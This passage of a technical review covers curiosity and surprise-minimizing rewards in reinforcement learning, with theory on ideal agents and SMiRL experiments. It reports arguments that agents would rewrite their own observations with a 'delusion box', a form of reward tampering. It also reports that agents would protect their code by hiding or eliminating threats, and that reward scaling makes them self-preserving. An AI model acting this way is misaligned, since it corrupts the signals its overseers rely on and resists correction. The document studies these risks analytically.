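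In the room example, an agent that has to learn that the random screen's bits are fair gains about 2.2 bits of information from its first look and 0.06 from its 101st. The rest of the roughly 8 bits of expected surprise is expected noise, about 5.8 bits on the first look and 7.9 on the 101st. By then, an agent rewarded for its surprise still gets about 8 bits per look, while one rewarded for information gain gets almost nothing.

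Even an agent rewarded for exact information gain has a reason to watch noise at first. The first hundred looks at the screen yield about 22 bits in total, compared with 8 from the card. The agent does best to read the card first, because that takes only one look, and then to watch the screen until it has established that the bits are random. The next hundred looks add only about 4 bits. In principle, an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching the noisy TV forever, while one rewarded for exact information gain is only delayed by it.

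How long the delay lasts depends on the agent's model. After many looks, the gain from one more is roughly $k/2n$ nats, where $n$ is the number of looks and $k$ is the number of parameters the agent must learn. A model that treats the eight bits as independent has eight parameters. A model with a separate probability for each of the 256 patterns has 255, so the screen is about 32 times as rewarding for the same large $n$. A model with a separate probability for each pattern could never finish learning a 42-by-42 picture of noise.

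### Approximations that noise can fool

*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), a survey of intrinsic rewards, treats maximizing information gain as the best strategy in an environment whose rules don't change. But calculating the gain exactly requires the full distribution over the model's parameters, which is generally intractable for a neural network, as *VIME* (2016) notes. VIME (variational information maximizing exploration) therefore approximates the distribution with a simpler one. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), VIME was the first method to use an information-gain bonus with a Bayesian neural network. It was slower than a surprise bonus in a speed test by Achiam and Sastry, taking 6 minutes and 21 seconds to reach 15 rounds of training, compared with 3 minutes and 23 seconds.

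A cheaper approximation is to train several networks and reward the agent where they disagree. Pathak and colleagues start five networks from different random weights, train each on a different random sample of the agent's experience, and use the variance of their predictions:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\big\|f_i(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_j[f_j(s,a)]\big\|^2\Big].$$

The networks disagree in unfamiliar places because none of them has had enough data. In front of noise, they should all come to predict the average, so the disagreement fades even though each prediction is still wrong. On the random screen, for example, every network ends up predicting about ½ for each bit, and its squared error, added over the eight bits, stays at about 2. If each network averages $n$ resampled observations, the disagreement is about $2/n$, or 0.02 after a hundred observations. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian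 Surprise* (2021) describes this disagreement, measured as variance, as an approximation of the information gained about the model.

The approximation fails if the networks agree because they make the same errors rather than because they have enough data. Furutanpey and Dustdar measured a disagreement of only about $10^{-7}$ in a related ensemble, which predicted future returns, and attribute this to its members converging after training on shared targets. The approximation can also fail in the opposite direction. If noisy images keep changing the networks' predictions in different ways, the networks will continue to disagree about a screen from which there is nothing left to learn.

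Visit counts have a similar weakness. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that counts, and "pseudo-counts" derived from a density model, can stand in for the information gain of an agent that keeps such a model. Furutanpey and Dustdar cite the underlying result, that information gain is at most $1/\hat N$, where $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count. A high count therefore guarantees that little is left to learn, but the agent may also have little to learn when the count is low. For example, a new image of random noise can have a count near zero, and so earn a large bonus, even though the agent learns almost nothing from it.

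Learning progress avoids the distribution over parameters altogether. Achiam and Sastry use the reward

$$r = \log q_t(s'\mid s,a) - \log q_{t-k}(s'\mid s,a),$$

which is how much more probable the model finds the transition after $k$ updates. When the model stops changing, the reward goes to zero, whatever noise remains. It can also go to zero too early. In a simulated task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, their model converged so quickly that the agent's reward was exactly zero before it had explored enough.

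### How long an entropy-seeking agent stays with the noise

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, calculate how strongly noise attracts an agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations. They assume that every observation can come from only one underlying state, so that the agent could always work out where it is. If $\mu_i$ is the share of time spent in state $i$ and $h_i$ is the entropy of the observations there, in nats, the total entropy is

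$$H(o) = \sum_i \mu_i h_i - \sum_i \mu_i\ln\mu_i.$$

The first sum is the average noise, and the second part is the state entropy. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each $\mu_i$ equal to the same constant, since the shares have to add up to 1. This gives $h_i-\ln\mu_i-1=\lambda$, and so

$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}.$$

Suppose there are three silent rooms, each of which always looks the same, and a fourth room that shows eight random bits. A silent room has $h=0$ and a weight of 1. The noisy room has $h=8\ln 2$ and a weight of 256. The agent therefore spends 256/259 of its time, or 98.8%, in the noisy room and about 0.4% in each of the others. These shares make all 259 possible observations equally common, which gives an entropy of 8.02 bits. That is barely more than the 8 bits the agent would get by never leaving the noisy room, while dividing its time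 equally among the four rooms would give only 4 bits.

If the agent minimizes observation entropy instead, the same formula for $H(o)$ implies that it will enter one silent room and stay there, which is the dark-room problem.

The exponential result assumes that the agent can divide its time freely, so the formula leaves out walls, walking distances and one-way doors. If the only door out of the noisy room locked behind the agent, it might be able to reach 98.8% only by staying in the room until near the end of the episode. The formula also treats the noise in each state as fixed and describes the best long-run behaviour, not how an agent learns it.

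Fickinger and colleagues attribute this distribution to an RND agent, which is questionable. RND rewards the error in predicting a fixed function, and Burda and colleagues designed it that way to remove the effect of randomness. Once the predictor has learned all 259 observations, the reward is zero in every room, so the agent has no reason to prefer the noisy one.

The label is defensible for an agent that is still learning. Suppose its bonus falls with the number of times it has seen each observation, and it always goes to the room with the highest expected bonus. The bonuses balance when it has seen each random pattern about as often as each silent room. This takes 256 visits to the noisy room for every visit to a silent one, the same proportions as in the formula. But this requires the predictor to learn every pattern separately. If learning some patterns makes others easier to predict,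 the noisy room's bonus falls sooner. The calculation is therefore sound for an agent that maximizes observation entropy, but only a rough guide to RND.

### Learning progress monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. Their method, learning progress monitoring, uses a dynamics network $f$, which predicts the next observation, and an error network $g$, which predicts how large the error of the previous version of $f$ would have been. If $\varepsilon^{(\tau)}$ is the logarithm of the mean squared error after update $\tau$, the reward is

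$$r_t = g^{(\tau)}(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}.$$

At each step, the agent acts, measures the error of its current dynamics network, stores the transition, and adds the error to a short queue, which held about a hundred entries in the experiments. After a fixed number of steps, it updates both the dynamics network and the error network. The queued errors come from before the update, so the error network always lags one version behind and can provide the earlier error for a before-and-after comparison. The reward is zero until the queue is full.

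On the random screen, the best prediction for each bit is ½, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25 both before and after an update, so the reward is zero. If an update moves the prediction for each bit on the card from 0.5 to within 0.1 of its true value, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.01 and the reward is $\ln 25$, or 3.2. A further update to within 0.01 lowers the error to 0.0001 and gives a larger reward of $\ln 100$, or 4.6, even though the prediction changes much less. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new one, so it continues until the error stops falling, which may be well after the agent last learned anything useful about the card.

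Hou and colleagues connect this reward to information gain with a theorem about an idealized version:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}[\log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta)]-\log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta_D).$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the agent's belief before it sees the data $D$, and $\theta_D$ is the parameter setting the agent fits to the data. The theorem assumes that the log-likelihood of the data is $-c\log\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)$ plus a constant, with $c$ positive, and that $\theta_D$ fits the data at least as well as the average setting does under the agent's new beliefs. The maximum-likelihood setting always satisfies the second assumption. Under these assumptions, $r$ is at least $\mathrm{IG}/c$, where IG is the information gain, and $r$ is zero when IG is zero. The converse also holds if different errors always mean different likelihoods.

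The proof becomes clearer if one writes out everything that separates the two quantities:

$$c\,r = \mathrm{IG}+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)+\Big(\log p(D\mid\theta_D)-\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}[\log p(D\mid\theta)]\Big).$$

Neither extra term can be negative, so $r$ is at least $\mathrm{IG}/c$, and it can be much larger. The bound doesn't show that more information always brings more reward, although Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain. Suppose one experiment decides between two equally likely models, and the better one fits $e^{10}$ times as well. The information gain is about 0.69 nats and $c\,r$ is 5. Another experiment picks out one of four equally likely models, which fits $e^4$ times as well as each of the others. The information gain is higher, at about 1.12 nats, but $c\,r$ is only 3.

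The theorem's assumptions also exclude the noisy TV, because the underlying model has independent Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere and a noisy TV produces more noise than its surroundings. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the result is hard to analyze without this assumption and rely on experiments for other cases. The proof also does not show that the theorem's average over possible parameter settings agrees with the error network's average over stored transitions.

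A second theorem is meant to show why the averaging is necessary, by finding individual parameter settings for which a simple before-and-after comparison is negative even though the information gain is positive. Such a setting would have to fit the data better than $\theta_D$. No such setting exists if $\theta_D$ is the exact maximum-likelihood setting, which is the recommended choice. The argument works only when the fit is approximate, as it is for a neural network in practice.

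### Control as a means to new data

None of these rewards gives the agent anything for stability itself. In the room example, once an agent rewarded for information gain knows what the switch does, it has no reason to keep the screen stopped.

Control can still help a curious agent learn. Suppose the running screen casts a flicker over the card, so that the agent misreads each bit a quarter of the time. One look at the card gives about 1.5 bits of information instead of 8. An agent that values early rewards has a reason to stop the screen first and read the card in a single look. After that, its reward is the same whether or not the screen starts again. If the screen instead showed a complicated sequence that the agent could learn, stopping it would cut off that information, so the same reward would favor leaving the screen on.

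Even an agent that maximizes observation entropy may learn to use the switch. Suppose a lamp shows whether the screen has stopped, and the agent can stop and restart it at any time. Each of the 256 stopped patterns is now a new silent state with a weight of 1. By the formula of Fickinger and colleagues, the agent should keep the screen stopped for 256/515 of the time, just under half. It would control the screen skilfully, but only to see more varied things. A curious agent's use of a switch is therefore not enough to show that it prefers a calmer environment.

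Inverse-dynamics features come closest to singling out what the agent can control, but the agent is rewarded for failing to predict those features. As it masters an object and its predictions improve, the reward from that object falls. With exact information gain or learning progress, the reward falls to zero everywhere once the agent has learned all it can, so every action becomes equally good. Any control the agent gained may survive as a habit of its policy or as knowledge in its model, but the reward no longer gives it a reason to use either.

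## Theory: ideal agents that seek predictability or knowledge

A trained agent may leave a switch alone because pressing it would not increase the agent's reward, or because the agent never found the switch during training. Theorists rule out the second possibility by studying ideal agents with unlimited computing power, which always find the best plan given their goal and what they know. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* and later work.

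AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which favors simple explanations, and drops every program that contradicts what it observes. It then picks the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over the programs that remain. If $h$ is the history of actions and observations so far, the value of the best plan is

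$$v(h) = w\,u(h)+\max_a\sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)\,v(hao).$$

Here $u(h)$ is the utility the agent gets at this step, $w$ is how much the step counts, and $\rho(o\mid ha)$ is the probability the agent assigns to observing $o$ after action $a$. In AIXI, $u$ is a reward from the environment.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines agents with goals other than reward. The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its best guess about the next observation is right, and 0 otherwise. The knowledge-seeking agent gets $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs that still fit the history. This utility counts only at a fixed future time, so the agent does best by ruling out as much weight as possible by then.

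The prediction seeker resembles a surprise minimizer such as SMiRL, but it predicts far better. Once it has found the pattern in a light that alternates between on and off, it makes no more mistakes about it. It has little need to calm its environment, because Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic and each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the true program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent makes at most about 1,000 mistakes in its life, whatever it does. Stopping a disturbance could only prevent some of those mistakes. With irreducible noise the mistakes would never end, so freezing a random screen would keep preventing them for as long as the agent lived.

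### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau then give the agents a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The program turns the environment's real output into what the agent observes. The rest of the environment has no access to that program.

They argue that the prediction seeker will use the box. Many possible environments contain one, and together they weigh more than the single true environment, so the agent needs fewer mistakes to become convinced that a box exists than to learn how everything else works. If the environments with a box had a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, about 20 mistakes would be enough, compared with up to 1,000 for the true program. The agent can then set the box to give a constant output and avoid the remaining mistakes. An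 agent that seeks ordinary reward also uses the box, because the box lets it set its reward to the maximum. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it switches once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The box is nearly useless to the knowledge seeker. The agent wrote the box's program, so every environment with a box predicts the same output, and observing that output rules none of them out. In the example, the total weight of the remaining environments can't fall below $2^{-20}$ if the agent relies on the box, while real observations could bring it down towards $2^{-1000}$. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, but they don't rule out occasional use.

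Ring and Orseau call these informal arguments "statements" and "arguments", not theorems. Their argument about the knowledge seeker covers a version that already knows the true environment when it plans, and they only expect a version that must learn the environment to behave the same way. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that the arguments are not complete proofs, and that the knowledge seeker's goal is too specialized to help designers who want an agent to do something else.

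Using the box is a form of hiding, since the world outside carries on as before. It also takes less effort than reaching any dark room, because the agent doesn't have to go anywhere.

### Staying alive

An agent with a delusion box still has something to lose if the environment can damage the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They compare each agent with a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

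For the prediction seeker, the paper analyzes a simple case in which the only program that can replace the agent is one that switches the box off and lets the real observations through. In a complicated world, the agent would predict many of those observations wrongly, so its best long-run plan is close to the survival agent's. But an agent that has replaced its observations cannot see threats, and to look for them it must accept prediction errors.

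This gives an agent that seeks predictability a reason to control something outside itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent in a similar position might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and the prediction-seeking agent has the same options. Eliminating threats would be a way of controlling the environment, but only the parts that endanger the agent or its box. The argument doesn't establish which option the agent would take.

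The knowledge seeker must also protect its code, because it can't choose good experiments without it. But survival isn't enough, since an agent can stay intact for years without learning anything.

Whether an ideal agent prefers survival can also depend on where its designer sets zero on the reward scale. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. They prove that rescaling the rewards can turn a suicidal agent into a self-preserving one, because a dead agent's future reward is effectively zero. Suppose a surprise minimizer loses 1 nat a step for its next ten steps. It prefers to die now, since that gives it 0 instead of −10. If the designer adds 2 to every step's reward, staying alive gives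 +10 and the preference reverses, although the ranking of states is unchanged.

### Knowledge seeking in a noisy world

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presented the original knowledge seeker as an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. This goal works well in deterministic environments but fails when there is real randomness. An agent that considers only deterministic programs has to treat a screen of random bits as the output of some very long program, and each new pattern rules out nearly all the programs that had fit until then. The agent therefore watches the screen forever, which is the noisy-TV problem in an agent with unlimited computing power.

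Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, let the hypotheses contain randomness and changed the goal to information gain about which hypothesis is true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the value of a policy $\pi$ after history $h$ as

$$V_{\mathrm{IG}}^{\pi}(h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu^{\pi}\,\|\,\xi^{\pi}\mid h\big).$$

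The sum runs over the candidate environments $\nu$, and $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the agent's current belief in each. $\xi$ is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by those beliefs. A candidate adds to the value only if its prediction differs from the average. If every candidate the agent still believes in models the screen's bits as fair coin flips, their predictions about the screen all equal the average, so watching it has no value.

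The older goal is to maximize the entropy of the agent's observations, which equals this value plus the expected noise. The two goals are the same when all the candidates are deterministic. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of agent eventually act optimally in every deterministic computable environment.

Entropy seeking can also fail without noise if the environment may end. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, one action has a 10% chance of producing an observation that would show which of two environments is real. Another has a 50% chance of producing an observation that is the same in both environments. The entropy seeker values the first action at about 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5 bits, so it takes the second and learns nothing.

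Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Most learners do not achieve this. An AIXI-style agent, for example, learns what its own policy leads to, but it may never discover that an action it avoids would have been better.

The formula for $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$ suggests why the result holds. No term in the sum is negative, so for the true environment $\mu$ and any policy $\pi$,

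$$w(\mu\mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu^{\pi}\,\|\,\xi^{\pi}\mid h\big)\;\le\;V_{\mathrm{IG}}^{\pi}(h)\;\le\;V_{\mathrm{IG}}^{*}(h),$$

where $V_{\mathrm{IG}}^{*}$ is the value of the most informative policy. If the agent's initial beliefs have finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn. An agent that keeps choosing the most informative policy must use it up, so $V_{\mathrm{IG}}^{*}$ falls to zero. Its belief in the true environment does not fall to zero, so the KL term must, for every policy, including those it never follows.

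The finite total also limits how long noise can delay the agent. The simple learner in the previous section, which had to estimate the bias of each bit on the screen, had no such limit.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids inescapable traps, since an agent in a trap has nothing more to discover. This protection seems to depend on how much is left to learn. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that pressing a red button would leave it facing a blank screen forever, and otherwise expects the button to do nothing. Pressing it would give 0.47 bits of information. If the agent hasn't yet read the card with its eight unknown bits, it should do that first. Once it has learned everything else, it loses nothing by entering the trap and the best plan is to press the button, though in a world with much to learn, reaching that point could take a very long time.

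### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that explore in order to earn reward. They start from a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality, which means that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best it could get from its present position shrinks to zero. An agent at the bottom of a pit can therefore meet this standard by doing as well as is possible from there.

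If the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever, the theorem implies that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognizable, recurring opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, either the agent is destroyed or it ends up unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so losing every such means would be a severe loss of ability.

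The proof compares the real environment with a hypothetical one. Suppose the agent has tried something dangerous ten times and never tries it again, though it keeps getting the chance. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experience in both environments, so in the second it would miss that reward forever and break its guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent must repeat every computable course of action without limit if the situation for it keeps recurring. If each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand.

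Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap shrink to zero, but it leads to nearly the same result. Either destruction happens or it stops being regularly accessible.

The theorem covers any event, including the random screen stopping for good. An agent with the strong guarantee will therefore eventually stop the screen permanently, unless it first loses the chance, for example by breaking the switch. So it may change its environment permanently without preferring the result.

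The theorem does not apply to AIXI, which has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of ½. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other action always gives 0, and a 50% chance that it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to take the certain ½.

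Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to leave exploration to a mentor, who may be a person. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. When it keeps control, it maximizes expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof requires Mentee's initial beliefs to include the mentor's true policy. Safety during exploration requires a mentor who avoids disasters. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly.

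An approximate version of Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 cells. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

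In an online discussion of the theorem in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant concluded that even the weak guarantee is too much to require and asked what weaker guarantee would still be useful. The only suggestion in reply was the result about matching a mentor.

### How far this applies to trained agents

Nobody can build these agents exactly. Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI needs computing time of order $t\cdot2^{\ell}$ to do at least as well as every agent limited to time $t$ and size $\ell$. When $\ell$ is 100 bits, $2^{\ell}$ is about $10^{30}$. Later extensions have the same difficulty, and *QKSA* (2023), which adapts the knowledge seeker to quantum systems, notes that such agents are generally uncomputable.

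The theorem on destruction applies least directly, because it needs an agent that never dismisses the possibility that one more attempt will lead to paradise. A neural network trained on a fading novelty bonus doesn't keep a list of every computable environment, and it stops exploring when the bonus is gone. It has no guarantee of optimality, so the theorem doesn't predict its destruction. The theorem does rule out an exploration bonus that both guarantees eventual optimality in every environment and keeps the agent safe.

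Training in a simulator also hides the danger, because a game that restarts after each death lets a curious agent die thousands of times while it learns. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed for worlds where every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically where some mistakes are permanent.

Trained agents also have short horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99, 99% of the total discount weight falls within the next 459 steps, so the agent has almost no reason to search for a switch or a delusion box that takes a thousand steps to find.

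The delusion box argument depends less on unlimited computation. It depends on whether the agent gains more by changing its observations than by leaving them alone, and the same is true of a trained agent that can turn a camera towards a blank wall. The ideal agent will find the wall by planning, but a trained agent has to come across it during training.

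## Experiments: surprise minimizers that see the whole environment

Berseth and colleagues (ICLR 2021) tested whether a trained surprise minimizer learns to calm its surroundings. They used SMiRL, which rewards states that are familiar within the current episode, to train agents in Tetris, two levels of VizDoom (a research version of Doom) and the HauntedHouse maze, and on a simulated two-legged robot.

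They compared it with two novelty seekers, RND and ICM, and with an agent trained directly on the task score, which they call an oracle. ICM (intrinsic curiosity module) is the inverse-dynamics method of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues. The results are averages over 6 or 12 runs, each with a different random seed.

Only the Tetris agent sees its whole environment. The Doom agents get a first-person picture, but in the TakeCover level they can only step left or right, so they can't turn away from the monsters. The robot's state is made up of measurements of its own body. In HauntedHouse, the agent sees only part of the maze.

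### Clearing rows in Tetris

The Tetris board is 4 cells wide and 10 high, and each piece has three squares. Four pieces have as many squares as three rows, so the agent has to clear 75 rows for every 100 pieces to keep the stack from growing. The board holds only 40 squares, so an agent that places 100 pieces without losing must have cleared at least 65 rows.

The surprise minimizer learned to do this. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020), a summary of an earlier version of the work, reports near-perfect play after 2,000 rounds of training, with no lost games and results on par with the oracle. ICM built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and its score got worse as training went on.

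The difference comes from the reward. With the add-one counts used earlier for a single on/off feature, a cell that stays empty for 100 steps adds 4.6 nats of surprise in total, while a cell that is full for half of those steps adds about 71. So the agent gains a lot by keeping the upper rows empty, which it can do only by clearing the lower ones. It can't keep the board full, because if it did, the stack would reach the top and the game would restart with an empty board.

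This is the clearest case of environmental control in the experiments. The blocks would pile up if the agent did nothing useful, but the agent removes them, and the number of cleared rows measures this directly.

### Dodging, hiding and keeping balance

In the two Doom levels, TakeCover and DefendTheLine, monsters throw fireballs at the agent, and the researchers measured how much damage it took. The surprise minimizer learned to dodge, which keeps explosions out of its view. The agent was invulnerable, so a hit didn't end the episode, and the only penalty was the surprise it caused. Dodging is avoidance, because the monsters throw as many fireballs as before. The novelty seekers' scores got worse over training here too.

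In HauntedHouse, where enemies chase the agent, the doors to the safe room change position between episodes. The surprise minimizer learned to search for the doors and reach the room. Hiding this way takes skill, since the agent has to explore while being chased, but the enemies are still as active as before when it reaches the room.

The robot is harder to classify. In the Cliff task it starts out sliding towards an edge, in Treadmill it stands on a small platform moving backwards, and in Pedestal it has to keep its balance while random forces push it and objects hit it. The researchers measured the share of episodes in which it fell. The surprise minimizer learned to brace against the ground at the cliff edge, to jump forward on the treadmill, and to stay on the pedestal. According to Berseth, ICM made the robot jump off the cliff and roll around on the treadmill, which increased the variety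 and number of its falls.

The surprise minimizer controlled the robot's body in these tasks, but it didn't stop the treadmill or the thrown objects. The density model was fitted to the joints, so the reward didn't cover them. The reward also doesn't penalize falling directly. A robot lying still is in a familiar state, so a fall lowers the reward mainly through the unusual postures on the way down, and the agent succeeds only if staying steady also keeps it upright.

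Berseth and colleagues also ran the method on Atari games and describe the agent's behaviour in two of them. In Assault, the agent hides. In Carnival, a shooting gallery, it changes the environment by leaving fewer moving objects on the screen.

| Environment | What the surprise minimizer did | Type of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Cleared rows | Changes the environment |
| Carnival | Left fewer moving objects | Changes the environment |
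| Cliff | Braced at the edge | Controls its body, avoids the drop |
| Treadmill | Jumped forward | Controls its body, avoids the edge |
| Pedestal | Kept its balance under pushes | Controls its body, disturbance continues |
| TakeCover, DefendTheLine | Dodged fireballs | Avoids the disturbance |
| HauntedHouse | Searched for doors to the safe room | Hides |
| Assault | Hid | Hides |

As the theory predicts, the agent changed the environment in Tetris, where it had nowhere to go, and hid in HauntedHouse, where the designers had built a refuge. None of these environments offers both a good hiding place and a similarly easy way to stop the disturbance, so the experiments don't show which a trained agent would choose.

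### When a novelty bonus helps

Surprise minimization alone was enough in Tetris, TakeCover, Cliff and Pedestal. In Treadmill and HauntedHouse, the agent did better with an added novelty bonus. The bonus in Treadmill came from ICM.

The likely reason is how often an agent finds the right behaviour by accident. In Tetris, falling pieces change the board whatever the agent does, and on a board four cells wide even careless play sometimes completes a row. The surprise minimizer then only has to learn that completing a row leads to more familiar boards. Nothing on the treadmill makes the robot jump forward well, and the enemies in HauntedHouse don't push the agent through the doors. An agent rewarded for familiar states has little reason to try either behaviour for the first time.

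HauntedHouse also shows that a trained agent accepts surprise now to have less later. Surprise rises early in the episode, while the agent moves through unfamiliar hallways looking for the doors, and falls after it reaches the safe room. The theory predicts this pattern for a long horizon.

A bonus for entering unfamiliar places makes that pattern harder to interpret, though, because it could cause the same early rise even if the agent's surprise term covered only the next step. Better evidence of foresight would be a rise that appears in an agent with only the surprise reward and disappears when the horizon is shortened.

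Berseth and colleagues also added the surprise reward to an ordinary task reward:

$$r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s)+\alpha\, r_{\text{SMiRL}}(s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much familiarity counts. The combination sped up learning, and a robot learning to walk fell less often. These results make the method useful as a steadying influence. They say less about control, because the task reward already favors staying upright and the surprise term may simply give the same advice at every step instead of occasionally.

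### Measuring how unstable an environment is

To recognize unstable environments, Berseth and colleagues use the total of two entropy differences from the first section. If $H_S$, $H_N$ and $H_R$ are the state entropies of the surprise minimizer, the novelty seeker RND and a random agent, this score is

$$(H_S-H_R)+(H_N-H_R)=H_S+H_N-2H_R.$$

This is negative when $H_R$ is above the midpoint of $H_S$ and $H_N$, so an environment counts as unstable if the level of disorder under random behaviour is closer to a novelty seeker's than to a surprise minimizer's.

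The scores include −10.4 for Tetris, 4.3 for Gravitar, −43.4 for DefendTheLine and 14.3 for Berzerk. Berzerk is a maze full of hostile robots, so enemies alone evidently don't make an environment unstable in this sense.

In River Raid, the trained surprise minimizer ended with higher state entropy than the trained novelty seeker, the opposite of the expected order. One possible reason is that the river scrolls past as the player's plane flies, so an agent that survives sees more of it than one that keeps crashing. The score is meaningless for this game because $H_S$ and $H_N$ do not mark the calm and disordered ends of the range.

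The figures also have smaller problems. Berseth and colleagues print them in two tables, one showing that RND raised entropy in TakeCover and the other that it lowered it, and one of the tables has three totals in the wrong rows. The sizes of the scores are also hard to compare across games. Entropy generally adds up over the features of a state, so scores can differ more for a Doom image than for a small Tetris board, and a score of −43.4 doesn't mean DefendTheLine is four times as unstable as Tetris.

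More seriously, the score depends on how well the method works. In a room whose screen shows random bits that no action can stop or hide, a surprise minimizer, a novelty seeker and a random agent would all have about the same state entropy, so the score would be near zero. A strongly negative score therefore identifies disorder that a surprise minimizer can reduce. This is useful to know before applying the method, but selecting environments by their scores means selecting those where the method lowers entropy.

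### Were the environments chosen to suit the method?

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that SMiRL escapes the dark-room problem by being used only in unstable environments, which change by themselves. The experimenter has kept the agent out of dark rooms, so the agent itself doesn't solve the problem.

A second objection is that designers usually build games so that losing is messy and playing well keeps things in order. Losing at Tetris fills the board, and a hit in Doom causes an explosion. An agent that prefers order will therefore score well without understanding the task, just as a curious agent scores well in a game where players find points by entering new rooms. If Tetris gave points for the greatest variety of patterns, the same surprise minimizer would do badly and ICM would appear skilled.

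The researchers also changed the rules of Doom and Tetris to stop agents from ending their episodes early. These changes were reasonable, and without them the experiments would have shown only that a short episode contains little surprise. But the method had its best results in the same environments that needed these changes.

Berseth and colleagues answer that unstable environments are the realistic ones. Berseth argues that simulated worlds such as video games may be unrepresentative, since natural forces and other agents in the real world create plenty of novelty without anyone looking for it. People build cities and supply them with water, food and power to keep their surroundings predictable. On this view, a benchmark in which nothing happens until the agent acts gives curiosity an unfair advantage, just as Tetris does for surprise minimization.

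That is a good defence of studying unstable environments, but it doesn't answer the objection about game design, because in the real world useful behaviour isn't reliably the orderly behaviour. Real surroundings are full of disturbances, but they also have many more places to hide from them than a Tetris board does. An agent could also escape surprise through its own death or shutdown, which no simulator setting can prevent in the real world.

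Later tests in a wider range of environments support the critics' view that minimizing surprise works only in some of them. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, including Berseth, 2024) reports that a surprise minimizer again mastered Tetris but stood still in a static maze and scored zero in the Atari game Freeway, where points come from crossing a busy road. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one, so low entropy has little to do with success in those games.

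### Procedurally generated games

In *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, Chen (2020) tested whether a preference for familiar states helps an agent handle levels it has never played. Chen used two games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. In CoinRun the agent runs past monsters to a coin, and in BossFight it dodges lasers and tries to destroy a starship. Chen added the surprise reward to the task reward in both games.

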